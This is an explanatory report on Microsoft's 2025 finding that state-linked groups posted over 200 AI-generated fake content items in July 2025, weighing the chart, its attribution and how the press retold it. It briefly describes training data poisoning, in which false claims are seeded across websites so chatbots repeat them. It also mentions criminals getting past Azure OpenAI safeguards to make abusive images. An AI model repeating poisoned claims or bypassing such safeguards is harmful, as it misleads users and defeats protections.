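# Microsoft's 2025 finding of a surge in AI-generated fake content by states

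## What Microsoft's October 2025 report says about states and AI

In October 2025, Microsoft reported that groups working for foreign governments were rapidly adopting generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video, to sway opinion abroad. The finding is on one page of its Digital Defense Report, an annual survey of threats to computer systems. Microsoft (2025) wrote that the use of AI in influence operations had "picked up aggressively" over the previous six months. These operations are covert or deceptive efforts, here by or for a state, to shape what people in another country believe or do. A chart on the same page appears to be the source of the widely reported figure of more than 200 pieces of AI-generated fake content in July 2025.

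### Who writes the report and what Microsoft can see

Microsoft announced the 2025 edition, the sixth, on 16 October in *Extortion and ransomware drive over half of cyberattacks*. Amy Hogan-Burney, the corporate vice president for customer security and trust, and Igor Tsyganskiy, the chief information security officer, signed the introduction. An appendix credits more than twenty teams, most of which do security research or engineering. The others include two government affairs offices and a data group whose listed duties include checking that the messages around public figures match the company's perspectives. Microsoft also sells security products and recommends some of them in the report. The findings are a company's account of its own observations, though that does not make them wrong.

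Unless a page gives other dates, the report covers Microsoft's fiscal year 2025, from 1 July 2024 to 30 June 2025, though the AI chart's axis runs to July 2025. Microsoft can see traces of hacking, such as suspicious logins, on a very large scale. It processes more than 100 trillion security signals a day from customers' computers, cloud services and sign-in systems, and screens about 5 billion emails. These signals help much less with propaganda, because a fake news video on another company's social network mostly leaves no trace in Microsoft's systems. Microsoft depends on people to search for such content.

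Those people work in the Microsoft Threat Analysis Center, which tracks states' influence operations and their malicious use of AI. According to Microsoft's page on the team, its analysts add geopolitical context to technical findings about hacking groups from a sister team, the Microsoft Threat Intelligence Center. The analysts speak at least 16 languages between them.

An influence operation, such as a state posting a forged news clip, targets people's beliefs. A cyberattack involves breaking into computers, stealing from them or stopping them running, as when a state copies a ministry's email. States also combine the two. According to Microsoft, after the war between Israel and Hamas began in October 2023, Iran paired targeted hacks with social media campaigns supporting Hamas. Microsoft discusses AI in both influence operations and cyberattacks but gives a count only for influence operations.

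### Three techniques on page 49

Page 49 covers influence operations. Microsoft calls a state-linked group a "nation-state actor" there, and defines the term in its glossary as one that a government sponsors or directs. The page lists three trends that the Threat Analysis Center observed during the year.

AI twinning means making a digital copy of a trusted news presenter and having the copy deliver a state's message. The software learns a face and a voice from recordings, which are plentiful for news presenters, and then generates video of that person speaking the operator's script. The result is a deepfake, which is AI-made or AI-altered audio, image or video that shows a person saying or doing something they did not. The operator gains the presenter's credibility, because a viewer who would ignore an unknown account may believe a familiar face in a familiar studio.

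Training data poisoning targets AI models in order to reach the people who use them. Developers train chatbots on large amounts of text, much of it from the open web. An operator who publishes the same false claim on enough websites can hope that it ends up in that text and that a chatbot later repeats it to users. Microsoft defines the technique as an "attempt" to insert misleading material, and offers no evidence on the page that any attempt changed a model's answers.

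Microsoft lists voice cloning and masking together. Cloning software reproduces a particular person's voice from samples, while masking usually means hiding the real speaker behind a different voice or face. Microsoft describes the pair as impersonation by AI audio and visual tools "in ways that skirt legal thresholds but challenge ethical norms", but it does not say which laws or thresholds it means.

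Microsoft gives no specific examples of any of this on page 49, and doesn't name a presenter, an affected chatbot or a country. The analysts presumably have cases, since they wrote of what they had observed, but readers learn only that these things happen, not how often or to what effect. Microsoft also wrote that combining AI with older methods, such as phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or access) and the recruitment of insiders, has made influence operations easier to scale, harder to trace and "more effective". It gives no measure of the gain in effectiveness on that page.

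### From spectacle to saturation

The page's larger claim is that "AI-first actors", Microsoft's term for groups that prefer AI-generated content and tools to traditional methods, are moving "from spectacle to saturation". This means producing a steady flood of lesser fakes, none of which matters much alone, rather than one striking fake, such as a president announcing a surrender, that has to fool many people before journalists debunk it. Microsoft says the purpose is to numb audiences and wear out the systems that detect synthetic media.

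This is plausible but thinly supported. Microsoft names no AI-first actor and does not estimate how many there are. It says some "appear to operate semi-independently", using stories that suit a state while keeping their distance from it. In its summary for governments, Microsoft (2025) refers to AI-first actors "including nation-state entities", which implies that others are not states. Microsoft is also inferring the motive from outside. A group might post in bulk to exhaust detection systems, or simply because each additional AI-generated post takes little extra effort or money.

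If the claim about saturation is right, the volume of fake content becomes a poor guide to its influence. The Threat Analysis Center already thinks along these lines. In Microsoft's *5 things you need to know about tracking today's nation-state threats* (2025), published seven weeks before the report, the team describes itself as less concerned with individual outputs than with impact, which it judges by three things:

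- scale, or how many people see the content;
- stakes, which are high when a politically sensitive topic comes out at a sensitive time, before an audience that relies on the information;
- stickiness, or how long the content lasts and how often people rework it and carry it to other platforms.

The team estimates that about 5% of actors cause 95% of the impact by this measure. However, the chart that made the news counts individual outputs.

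Microsoft also expects attribution, or judging who is behind an operation, to become harder as AI blurs the line between state-linked campaigns and opportunistic ones. This is probably because its analysts identify an actor by finding activity that shares techniques and infrastructure, such as accounts or websites, and pushes a consistent message at a specific audience. According to Microsoft, they rarely find a new actor, because groups stick with what works. During the 2024 US election, analysts could be quite sure within minutes who was responsible for a piece of content.

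All of that depends on groups having recognisable habits. If a government contractor, an unpaid sympathiser and a spammer seeking advertising money all use the same video generator and the same talking points, they become harder to tell apart. Contractors matter here because many of the most persistent actors that the team tracks are private companies working for governments. Any count of states' AI content depends on this kind of attribution, so the trend that Microsoft predicts would make its own numbers less certain over time.

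### AI in cyberattacks

Microsoft writes more often and more loosely about the use of AI in hacking. One of the report's ten main takeaways on threats is that attackers "have begun" using AI for a range of activities, including finding software flaws, running phishing campaigns, producing malware (hostile software) and analysing data. A diagram in the later chapter on AI lists about twenty uses, covering most stages of an attack.

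Before an attack, attackers can use AI to gather and summarise public information about an organisation and its staff. They can then use it to write fluent, personal phishing messages in languages they do not speak, without the clumsy grammar that used to give such messages away. AI can also help them build malware, or keep rewriting it so that security software fails to recognise it. Once inside, they can use AI to pick out valuable passwords. Microsoft describes most of this as automating work that used to take a lot of time.

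The diagram has no numbers, so it doesn't show how much of this activity comes from states, and Microsoft describes the attackers as anyone from "less-skilled individuals to sophisticated state-sponsored groups". The figures elsewhere in the report are not about states either. Microsoft reports that people clicked on 54% of AI-automated phishing emails, against 12% of standard ones. Those results come from an experiment by the Harvard Kennedy School and others, so they show what AI phishing can achieve but don't measure governments' use of it. Attacks on user accounts rose by 32% in the first half of 2025, which Microsoft thinks "may reflect" greater use of AI to write convincing lures. That explanation is a guess, and the figure covers attackers of every kind.

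The report is also somewhat inconsistent about what already exists. In the introduction, Hogan-Burney and Tsyganskiy wrote that autonomous malware and AI agents "are now capable of adapting their tactics on the fly". Ten pages later, under threats expected to grow over the next year, the report predicts that attackers "will" deploy autonomous malware and "could" use adaptive agents. The forecast is the safer reading because neither passage describes an incident.

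Neither the chapter on states nor the chapter on AI contains a count of AI use in state cyberattacks. Microsoft observed 623 events of state activity in the United States, 603 in Israel and 277 in Ukraine, but it does not say how many involved AI.

### The four states

Microsoft profiles China, Iran, Russia and North Korea on one page each and doesn't mention AI in any of the four profiles. The table separates their hacking from what Microsoft reports about their use of AI.

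| State | Main aims of its hacking | Most targeted countries (share of total) | AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Espionage, including theft of commercial secrets | United States 35%, Thailand 14%, Taiwan 12% | Scored for AI influence content on page 49 |
| Iran | Espionage, above all against Israel | Israel 64%, United States 6%, United Arab Emirates 5% | Scored on page 49 |
| Russia | Espionage connected with the war in Ukraine | United States 20%, United Kingdom 12%, Ukraine 11% | Scored on page 49 |
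| North Korea | Money for the regime, and intelligence | United States 50%, Italy 13%, Australia 5% | Not scored; Microsoft describes AI-assisted job fraud in a separate post |

The percentages come from the notices Microsoft sends to customers when a state-linked group targets or breaches them, so they cover only Microsoft's customers. This affects the rankings. Ukraine is third among Russia's targets in the notices but first in Microsoft's separate tracking for Ukraine, with 25% of Russian operations.

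China's profile is the only one to discuss influence operations at any length. Chinese groups, Microsoft wrote, put significant effort in 2024 into gathering intelligence on elections around the world or trying to influence them. This is where one would expect to read about AI, and there is nothing. The rest concerns hacking: Chinese groups exploit newly published software flaws faster than before, and rely more on outside partners to find flaws and build malware. (The announcement differs on this point. It describes growing attacks on non-governmental organisations, where the profile describes growing partnerships with them.)

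Three Iranian groups targeted shipping and logistics firms in Europe and the Persian Gulf, possibly so they could interfere with commercial shipping later. Russian groups began to target small businesses in countries that support Ukraine, perhaps as a way into larger organisations. They also made more use of criminals' tools and networks.

The report's only evidence of AI use by China, Iran and Russia is on page 49, where a second chart gives each state's AI content an average score for sophistication and for impact. The text beside the chart doesn't describe anything that any of the three did.

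### North Korea's remote workers

North Korea is absent from that chart, but its scheme to earn money through remote work is the most concrete case of AI-assisted deception connected with the report. Skilled IT workers, most of them in North Korea, China or Russia, take remote jobs at foreign companies under false identities and send their pay to the North Korean government. Microsoft estimates that they submit tens of thousands of applications a month and bring in hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Some turn to extortion when an employer discovers them.

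The report's page on detecting these workers has no mention of AI either. It refers readers to a more detailed Microsoft post from June 2025, *Jasper Sleet*, titled after the company's name for the group. In October 2024, Microsoft's investigators found a public online repository with photographs of suspected workers, their résumés and email accounts, guides to identity theft, and records of work done and payments received. They used this and other evidence to follow the method.

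A worker first steals or rents a real person's identity. He then uses an AI tool such as Faceswap to put his own face on the stolen documents, and uses AI to place his photograph in a more professional setting. He also uses AI to polish his résumé, and Microsoft has seen grammatical errors disappear from such résumés over time. Some workers experiment with voice-changing software. An accomplice in the country where the job is based helps with identity checks and receives the company laptop, often keeping it with other laptops in a "laptop farm" so that the worker appears to log in from that country.

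Microsoft had suspended 3,000 Outlook and Hotmail accounts that such workers created. It had not directly seen any of them combine AI voice and AI video in an interview. If that worked, it would remove one of the scheme's weak points, the need for accomplices to stand in for the worker.

AI improves this fraud but is not essential to it. The US government found that more than 300 US companies had unknowingly hired such workers between 2020 and 2022, and Microsoft says the workers began using AI only in 2024. Unlike an influence operation, the fraud has to fool a recruiter in private and does not try to change anyone's political opinions, so a count of AI propaganda would presumably miss it.

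### How large a part of the report this is

State propaganda was a minor theme in Microsoft's 16 October announcement. Microsoft led with crime, saying that extortion or ransomware (software that locks data until the victim pays) drove at least 52% of attacks with known motives, while espionage alone drove 4%. The announcement included two sentences on states' use of AI in influence operations, and none of the report's ten takeaways on threats mentions the subject.

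Those percentages cover only cases in which customers called in Microsoft's incident response team and the team could work out what the attackers wanted. The 52% is the sum of 33% for extortion and 19% for ransomware or destruction. Microsoft classed another 37% as data theft, with no indication of who wanted the data or why, and some of that may have been spying. In its summary for governments, Microsoft says more broadly that criminals, not states, carry out the vast majority of attacks.

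Companies call in incident responders when somebody has broken into their network, and using a fake newsreader does not require a break-in. The 4% therefore does not show that influence operations matter little.

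## What the July 2025 figure counts and how it compares with earlier years

The count reported in the news comes from Microsoft's chart on page 49, titled "Rapid growth in assessed AI content samples attributed to nation-state adversaries". The vertical axis shows the number of samples, from 0 to 250 in steps of 50. The horizontal axis shows the date each item appeared on a media platform, labeled every six months from January 2023 to July 2025. From these labels, a sample appears to be one item that Microsoft judged to be AI-generated and to come from a state-linked group.

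The number 200 appears only as a mark on the chart's vertical axis. Microsoft doesn't label the points with values or mention 200 in the surrounding text or its announcement. The web version of the report doesn't give a count of AI content either. Microsoft wrote on its Threat Analysis Center page that states' use of AI in influence operations "surged" in the first half of 2025, but gave no number.

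### Working back from the press reports

The figure reached the public through journalists. Klepper (2025), in *Microsoft*, a story for the Associated Press, reported more than 200 instances in July 2025, more than double the number in July 2024. Three days later Zhou (2025), in *Microsoft*, a story for the Epoch Times, also reported more than 200, but said this was more than four times the number in July 2024 and more than ten times the number in July 2023. Microsoft may have supplied these numbers, or the reporters may have read them off the chart, since "more than 200" would describe a point a little above the 200 mark.

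The ratios set upper limits on the counts for the earlier months. The chart's axis stops at 250, so the July 2025 count is presumably between 200 and 250, and those limits can't vary much.

| Reported comparison | Earlier month, if July 2025 was 200 | Earlier month, if July 2025 was 250 |
|---|---|---|
| More than double July 2024 (Klepper) | Below 100 | Below 125 |
| More than four times July 2024 (Zhou) | Below 50 | Below 63 |
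| More than ten times July 2023 (Zhou) | Below 20 | Below 25 |

Klepper and Zhou don't contradict each other. If Microsoft counted 45 samples for July 2024, then 200 is both more than double and more than four times as many. But "more than double" is a much weaker claim, and on its own it would also fit a July 2024 count of about 90.

The ceilings also don't establish whether growth sped up or slowed down. If the values for the three Julys were 19, 49 and 200, growth would have sped up from about 2.6-fold in the first year to about fourfold in the second. Values of 5, 45 and 200 would fit the same ratios, but growth would have slowed from ninefold to less than fivefold.

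July 2025 falls just after the report's stated year and within the next edition's reporting period of July 2025 to June 2026 (Microsoft, 2026). That edition's contents list has no section on AI in influence operations, and the takeaways and key figures in its web summary include no updated count (Microsoft, 2026).

### Monthly or cumulative

Microsoft doesn't say whether each point covers one month, some other period, or everything posted up to that date. The July 2025 figure could therefore mean that states posted more than 200 of these items in that month alone, or that Microsoft had found a little over 200 in total over two and a half years.

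The best clue is a September 2024 talk by Clint Watts, general manager of the Threat Analysis Center. According to Breaking Defense's *Deepfakes deepfail*, Watts said his team tracked every case it saw of a state using AI "in some form for internet activity" and had logged "hundreds of instances" in 14 months. The Washington Times (2024) reported the same figure and named the states as Russia, Iran and China.

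Watts's figure of "hundreds" is hard to reconcile with a cumulative chart. By the reported ratios, the chart's total for July 2024 would have been below 100, or 125 at most, only weeks before he spoke. Monthly counts fit much better. A count that rose steadily from 20 to 50 a month would add up to about 490 over 14 months, and even half of that would be "hundreds".

So the points are probably monthly. The clue isn't decisive, because Watts may have been counting more than the chart covers. For example, a propagandist who uses a chatbot to research an audience is using AI for internet activity but hasn't posted any AI content.

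If the figures are cumulative, they would still show growth, but on a much smaller scale. With a July 2025 total of 200, Zhou's ratios would mean that Microsoft found fewer than 50 items up to July 2024 and more than 150 over the following year. That is at least a threefold increase, but only about 13 new items a month.

### What makes one sample

Microsoft doesn't define "sample" beyond the wording on the axis. The same fake video posted by 50 accounts could count as one sample or 50, and a website full of AI-written articles could count as one or several hundred. The word might also mean that analysts picked out examples from a larger set.

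The count may leave out most text. Watts told the 2024 conference that the most overlooked use of language models was producing more content in foreign languages, usually as text. One person with a chatbot can produce 200 short articles in a day, so if every such article counted, 200 a month would be a remarkably low total for several governments together. Presumably the samples are mostly images, audio and video, or the analysts count a batch of text as one item.

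The chart counts items by the date they were posted, so analysts who discover an old campaign can add its items to earlier months. The counts for those months may have grown since Microsoft first drew up the chart, while recent months have had less time for such additions. Microsoft published the report eleven weeks after the end of July 2025, and some of that month's fakes had probably not been found by then, which would make the rise look smaller than it was.

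Missing early records, by contrast, would make the growth look larger than it was. If Watts's 14 months go back to the start of the log, the team began systematic tracking around July 2023. Anything on the chart from before then would have been found by searching backwards, after platforms and operators had deleted some of the posts. July 2023 is also the baseline for the tenfold comparison, and it would be roughly the first month of tracking. The comparison with 2024 is therefore more reliable, though it shows a smaller increase.

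### Two judgements behind every sample

To count an item, an analyst has to conclude that AI made it and that a state-linked group was responsible for it. Microsoft doesn't describe its test for AI origin. Investigators generally look for visible or audible flaws, such as lips that don't match the words, and run software trained to tell synthetic media from real recordings. They also check for hidden marks that some AI tools leave, and search for the original of any altered footage.

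All of these methods can fail. Reposting a file often strips out hidden marks, and compression can make a genuine recording look or sound artificial. A count also probably captures crude celebrity deepfakes more reliably than genuine clips with AI voice-overs. Watts said that people were good at spotting fakes of well-known figures because they had watched the real person so often. He thought manipulated audio was more likely to deceive, and that small edits to real video worked better than wholly generated clips.

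False alarms could substantially inflate both the count and its growth. If a detector wrongly flagged 5% of human-made posts, it would produce 50 false samples from 1,000 such posts, as many as Microsoft may have counted for all of July 2024. If the groups' output grew to 4,000 human-made posts, the same detector would produce 200 false samples with no AI involved. Human review presumably removes most of these errors, but Microsoft doesn't give an error rate.

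Misattribution can make the count too high or too low. A state-linked account may repost a fake that an unconnected person made for fun, which inflates the count. Missed fakes may be more common, because Microsoft's analysts identify state groups by habits they already know, and a new group that uses AI from the start would have none of those habits.

Analysts count an item only if they recognise it as AI-generated and attribute it to a state. If they recognise 70% of the AI content and correctly attribute 70% of that, they count about half of it. The true number of items in July 2025 could easily be several times 200.

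### Is the rise real?

An incomplete count can still show the correct trend if it captures the same share of the content each year. If Microsoft had found a tenth of states' AI content in both years, a fourfold rise in the count would mean a fourfold rise in the content. But the share may have changed. Better detection tools, more analysts, more hours spent searching or a decision to track another group would each raise it, and a single prolific group could add dozens of samples a month. Microsoft publishes nothing about any of these factors.

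If the amount of material had not changed, a fourfold rise in the count would require the team to have gone from finding, say, 20% of it to finding 80% within a year. That is hard to believe of a team that had already spent a year logging every case it saw when that period began. A doubling would require only a move from 40% to 80%, which is conceivable. Better detection alone could therefore explain the smaller of the two increases reported in the press, but is unlikely to explain the larger one.

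Random variation is too small to explain a rise from 50 to 200. If items appeared independently, a month with an expected count of 50 would usually fall within about 7 of that number, and a month with an expected count of 200 within about 14. Propaganda comes in campaigns, so real counts vary more, but it would take a very big campaign to produce that rise.

Attention to elections also seems to weaken the sceptical reading. July 2024 fell during a US presidential campaign, and the Paris Olympics opened that month. Microsoft published reports on Russian efforts to disrupt the Games and on foreign interference in the election, and Watts described the run-up to the vote as his team's "busy season". Microsoft was probably searching unusually thoroughly then, and there was probably plenty to find, yet the count a year later was at least twice as high.

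July 2025 was probably not an unusual month, because Microsoft describes the surge as running through the first half of the year. Still, a particular event could have raised the July figure too. In August, Microsoft wrote of ongoing conflicts in Eastern Europe, South Asia and the Middle East, any of which might produce a burst of fakes.

States also had a plausible reason to use more AI. Watts said in September 2024 that all the Russian groups his team had seen had tried deepfakes and gone back to small video manipulations, largely because the tools weren't good enough. He described China as having more AI tools but struggling with foreign cultures. AI video improved a great deal over the following year, which removed much of the Russian groups' reason for avoiding deepfakes. July 2024 may also have been a low point for Russia's use of AI, in which case part of the increase was a return to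 something these groups had already tried.

The count is decent evidence that state-linked groups were posting considerably more AI content in mid-2025 than a year before, though exactly how much more is much less certain. Microsoft compiled all the figures, apparently using the same unit, and the rise is too large for small errors to explain.

### What the count leaves out

The increase in AI content doesn't show whether states relied more heavily on AI, because Microsoft doesn't report how much these groups posted in total. If a group posted 50 AI items among 1,000 posts one year and 200 among 4,000 the next, its AI output would have quadrupled while AI's share of its posts stayed at 5%.

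The chart doesn't divide the samples by country either, so readers can't tell whether the growth came from one government or from several.

Each sample also counts the same no matter how many people saw it. Watts warned in 2024 that AI lets propagandists make more of everything, "but it doesn't mean it'll be very good". DiResta (2026) writes in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that generative AI can raise the quantity and quality of campaigns, but that their effect on public opinion remains in question.

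### The scores for sophistication and impact

Microsoft also tries to measure more than volume in a separate chart on page 49, which plots the average sophistication of each country's AI content against its average impact, both on a scale from 0 to 10. The chart covers China, Iran and Russia in two periods, July to December 2024 and January to June 2025. Microsoft doesn't explain why it left out North Korea, but job fraud has no public audience to measure.

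The impact score combines the content's potential stakes, reach and persistence, much like the Threat Analysis Center's general test of impact. It doesn't measure whether the content changed anyone's mind. Analysts can observe reach and persistence through views and reposts, but their rating of potential stakes is an opinion about what might have happened.

Microsoft publishes no scoring rules. It doesn't say how it weighs the three parts, what would score a 10, or whether two analysts would give the same item the same score. It doesn't define sophistication. It also doesn't say how many samples each average is based on, so a change in a country's score between the two periods could reflect a real change or a few unusual items.

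Averages are also a strange choice here because the typical item hardly matters if a few actors cause nearly all the impact, as the team believes. For example, a state might post ten fakes, of which one scores 8 for impact and nine score 1, for an average of 1.7. If it posts a hundred six months later, of which five score 8 and the rest score 1, the average falls to 1.35 even though the state now has five successful fakes instead of one.

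## How the finding was reported

Most people who heard about the finding heard about it through one news story. The Associated Press sent Klepper's article to the many outlets that republish its work on 16 October 2025, the day Microsoft announced the report. The Manila Bulletin published it the next day, and The Financial Express in Bangladesh the day after. Both kept the agency's headline, "Microsoft: Russia, China increasingly using AI to escalate cyberattacks on the US", as did the trade publication SecurityWeek. In India, NDTV ran the text under its own headline, "Microsoft Warns Russia, China And Iran Using AI As Cyber Weapon".

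### The Associated Press story

Klepper began by reporting that Russia, China, Iran and North Korea had sharply increased their use of AI to deceive people online and to attack the United States. The next sentence gave the figure of more than 200 as the main evidence. Most of the rest was about hacking, including the use of AI to turn clumsy phishing emails into fluent English, attacks on hospitals and transport networks, and American companies' reliance on outdated defences.

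Klepper quoted two people by name. Amy Hogan-Burney of Microsoft, who oversaw the report, called this "a pivotal moment" and said that "you absolutely must invest in your cybersecurity basics". Nicole Jiang is the chief executive of Fable, a San Francisco company that uses AI to detect fake employees. She called the field "a cat-and-mouse game" in which AI helps defenders as well as hackers.

Neither quotation is about propaganda. Hogan-Burney's advice is sound for a company worried about stolen passwords, but it does nothing about a fake news video on a social network. Both women work for companies that sell protection against the threats in the story. Klepper explained what Fable sells, but didn't mention that Microsoft sells security products. He didn't quote anyone who studies influence operations.

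### Iran's reply and the older denials

Iran's mission to the United Nations emailed a statement to the Associated Press the same day. The mission rejected allegations that Iran was responsible for cyberattacks on the United States, and said that Iran "does not initiate any form of offensive cyber operation against any state". It added that Iran was a victim of such operations and would respond in proportion. NDTV published the first version of Klepper's article, which went out without this reply.

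The passages that Klepper quoted deny hacking, the accusation in the headline, but don't address AI-generated fake content, which is what Microsoft counted. The word "initiate" also doesn't rule out retaliation.

Russia and China do not appear to have responded directly to the 2025 report, so Klepper gave their general position instead. Both countries, like Iran, deny using cyber operations for espionage, disruption or disinformation, and China says the United States is trying to "smear" it while carrying out its own cyberattacks.

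China had replied to Microsoft before. In February 2024, after Microsoft said that state-backed hackers were using its AI products, the South China Morning Post quoted Liu Pengyu, a spokesperson for China's embassy in Washington, objecting to "groundless smears". In response to the 2024 edition of the Digital Defense Report, Liu accused the United States of spreading disinformation about Chinese hacking, according to ABC News' *Cyber criminals are increasingly helping Russia and China target the US*.

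Three days after the 2025 report came out, China accused the US National Security Agency of hacking China's national time centre (Fortune, 2025). Nothing in the accusation connects it to Microsoft, and the timing may be a coincidence. China's foreign ministry addressed AI more directly the following March, in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the U.S. Using AI to Empower Cyberattacks* (2026). When a journalist asked about reports that the Pentagon wanted AI tools to search China's power grids for weaknesses, the spokesperson called the United States the leading source of instability in cyberspace.

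These denials are weak evidence, since governments deny covert operations whether or not they run them. But Microsoft also gave no examples on page 49 that a government could rebut.

### Where the story departs from the report

The biggest problem is the headline, which was about cyberattacks on the United States, while the chart counts content posted online and has no information on target countries. Some of those fakes may have been aimed at Ukrainians, Israelis or Taiwanese. Klepper's text is more careful and describes the 200 as instances of "using AI to create fake content online". Zhou's article for the Epoch Times has the same mismatch, opening with influence campaigns under a headline about "AI-aided cyberattacks".

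The headline has some support elsewhere in the report. In their introduction, Hogan-Burney and her co-author wrote that states were using AI to develop both their cyber and influence operations, but they did not support this general statement with a count of AI-assisted cyberattacks.

Klepper named four states, while Microsoft's chart of sophistication and impact covers only China, Iran and Russia. His opening sentence is defensible because North Korea's remote workers do use AI to deceive employers online. But he put the 200 figure directly after it, which suggests that North Korea contributed to the count, and Microsoft doesn't say whether it did. Klepper also wrote that the North Korean workers use their access to steal secrets or install malware. Microsoft is more cautious about malware, saying in its profile of the country only that the workers "could" use their positions to deliver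 it.

Klepper wrote that "criminals and foreign adversaries" target the United States most, followed by Israel and Ukraine. That order comes from Microsoft's table of state activity. In the table that also covers criminals, the United Kingdom is second.

| Rank | All cyber threats, January to June 2025 | Observed state activity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | United States, 24.8% | United States, 623 events |
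| 2 | United Kingdom, 5.6% | Israel, 603 |
| 3 | Israel, 3.5% | Ukraine, 277 |

Zhou kept the two tables separate, which matters in a story about attacks on the United States. The country is far ahead when criminal activity is included, but in state activity alone it leads Israel by only 20 events, or about 3%. Neither table covers the intended audience of the AI-generated content.

### How the number changed in retelling

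Other outlets then shortened the story, and several changed the figure's meaning in the process. Ground News, a site that collects and summarises news, described the 200 items as "AI-driven cyberattacks", extending the headline's confusion to the number itself. This was the most misleading change, because 200 cyberattacks by four governments in a month would be very different from 200 fake posts.

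MarketBeat, a stock market site, printed the full Associated Press text beneath a list of "key points", one of which wrongly dated the 200 instances to July 2024. Microsoft found no more than half that many in that month. The mistake probably arose because Klepper wrote "this July" for July 2025 and gave a year only for the July he was comparing it with. The list also promotes five stocks to own in November, which suggests that software produced it.

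UNB, a Bangladeshi news agency, wrote that the July figure was more than double the cases recorded in 2024, which compares one month with a whole year. If that were true, July 2025 would have had more than 24 times as many items as an average month of 2024, instead of the two or four times that Klepper and Zhou reported for July 2024. UNB also reworded one of Klepper's own sentences, about AI translating phishing emails and cloning officials, and presented it as a quotation from Microsoft's report. The copy in The Financial Express, which credits UNB, has the comparison right, so somebody probably introduced the error when rewriting the text.

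Klepper's wording may have encouraged this. He compared July 2025 with July 2024, but then with "the number seen in 2023", which sounds like a full year. Zhou's version is clearer because it compares July with July in both cases. NDTV's subheading said the count was double "last years figure", and CircleID's *Microsoft Warns Extortion Drives Majority of Attacks Amid AI Escalation* said it was more than double "the previous year". Both phrases could refer to either July or the full year. NDTV's staff otherwise left the agency's text unchanged, so the accurate comparison still appeared a few lines down.

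The most muddled retelling is Mammoth Times' *AI-Powered Cyberwarfare* (2025), by TokenRing AI, a company that sells AI tools. It gives the 200 figure correctly, but mixes it with Microsoft and OpenAI's February 2024 findings about particular hacking groups. It also quotes Amit Yoran, the chief executive of the security company Tenable, on the opening of "Pandora's Box", and calls this an initial reaction to the new report. Yoran's remark was 20 months old and comes from Bajak (2024), *Microsoft says Iran, North Korea, Russia and China are beginning to use*, an Associated Press story about the February findings.

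Microsoft's wording of a different figure was ambiguous and may have been misread. The company wrote that the ten countries most affected by Russian activity outside Ukraine all belong to NATO, "a 25% increase compared to last year". Moldova Live took this to mean that Russian cyberattacks had risen by 25%. Microsoft may only have meant that the number of NATO members in the top ten had risen from eight to ten, which is also a 25% increase.

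### What the security press reported

Publications for security professionals mostly wrote about criminals and stolen passwords instead. ITPro's *Microsoft issues warning over "opportunistic" cyber criminals targeting big business* followed Microsoft's announcement closely but left out its two sentences on AI in influence operations. TechRadar's *Hackers are stealing the keys and walking through the front door* led with stolen credentials. Help Net Security's *What Microsoft's 2025 report reveals about the new rules of engagement* began with passwords and ransomware and mentioned synthetic media in influence campaigns near the end, without giving the 200 figure.

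Sivesind (2025), in *Decoding the Microsoft Digital Defense Report 2025*, discussed deepfakes as a tool for fraud. He advised companies to train executives and finance teams to recognise synthetic audio, video and text, because a criminal might use these to impersonate a colleague.

This emphasis was closer to Microsoft's own, and it suited the readers. A security manager can require a second proof of identity at sign-in, but can't do much about a fake newsreader on somebody else's platform. The Associated Press was writing for the general public, so it reasonably focused on the part of the report relevant to what people see online.

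The trade press also made mistakes. *Microsoft Warns* (Underhill, 2025) ran under a headline saying that ransomware powers most cyberattacks, but Microsoft's figure of just over half covered extortion and ransomware combined. The two kinds of coverage also overlapped. SecurityWeek ran the Associated Press story, CircleID reported both the extortion finding and the 200 figure, and CRN Asia's *Japan and India seeing highest cybercrime activity in APAC* included Microsoft's claim that states were flooding the internet with synthetic media.

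Of these stories, those that gave the 200 figure didn't explain what counted as an instance or how Microsoft had decided that a government was behind it. Some scepticism about AI threats in general came from inside the company. In *The New Frontlines of Cybersecurity* (2025), an episode of The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast, the Microsoft researcher Crane Hassold spoke of a "boogeyman of AI", the belief that criminals now use it to launch undetectable attacks. The host, Sherrod DeGrippo, said attackers mostly use AI as other people do, for research, tidying up text and getting started on code. Their remarks were about cyberattacks and don't bear on the count of fake content, but they contrast with the headlines that the report had produced six days earlier.

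### Microsoft's commercial interest

Microsoft sells security products, so it profits from the fear of cyberattacks. *Insights from the 2026 Microsoft Digital Defense Report* (Cox, 2026), which introduces the next edition, appears on a web page whose menu lists Defender, Entra, Sentinel and other Microsoft security products. The 2025 report also contains some marketing. On the page after the AI charts, Microsoft advises companies to watch for foreign recruitment of their staff and gives Communications Compliance as an example of a tool that can help, without mentioning there that the tool is its own. In the summary for governments, the passage on AI in influence operations is on the same page as the slogan that "defending AI with AI" is a necessity and a strategic advantage.

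China's government, which has an obvious interest in discrediting American warnings, has made a related accusation about them in general. In *Spokesperson's Remarks on Report Revealing Truths of US Hyping up* (2024), its foreign ministry cited Chinese reports that a wish for bigger budgets was behind the alarm over Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that the United States links to China.

A commercial motive could affect how Microsoft presented the finding without Microsoft inventing anything. It could influence which trend to put in a chart, which start date to use, or whether to write that activity "picked up" (the phrase in the announcement) or "picked up aggressively" (the phrase in the report). Such influence is hard to detect from outside.

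But the motive is weaker for this figure than for most of the report. Sign-in protection and email filters don't stop propaganda on social media, so a rise in fake videos does little to help sell them. The figure also doesn't appear in the announcement, where Microsoft would probably have put it if it had wanted the number to sell products. Microsoft also has some reason to play down the misuse of generative AI, because it sells such tools. The summary for governments describes criminals getting around the safeguards on its Azure OpenAI service to make abusive images.

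Microsoft in effect answers doubts about its independence by pointing to its reach. *AI's double-edged influence* (2025), a marketing flyer for the report, refers to the company's "unique vantage point" and its billions of users. On the podcast, DeGrippo cited 1.5 billion devices, and Chloe Messdaghi, who leads the report, said about 200 people had contributed to it. Few organisations can watch so many break-ins at once, and a university team couldn't reproduce Microsoft's figures on password attacks.

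That is a good reason to take the company seriously on hacking, but a weaker one to trust its count of AI-generated content, because Microsoft's analysts have to search for that content on other companies' platforms. Outside researchers can search those platforms too, but they don't have Microsoft's list of samples or its reasons for attributing each one to a state, so they can't check the 200 figure even where they can see the same posts.

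## What other evidence shows

Outside researchers can check other sources for signs of the same rise and for what the chart leaves out, such as how good the content was and whether anyone saw it. The closest comparison is with Microsoft's reports from other years.

### Microsoft before and after 2025

In its 2022 annual report, Microsoft treated synthetic media as an emerging trend. In February 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI reported that hacking groups linked to Russia, China, Iran and North Korea had used language models to research targets, translate documents and fix code. The two companies had found no significant attack that depended on the models.

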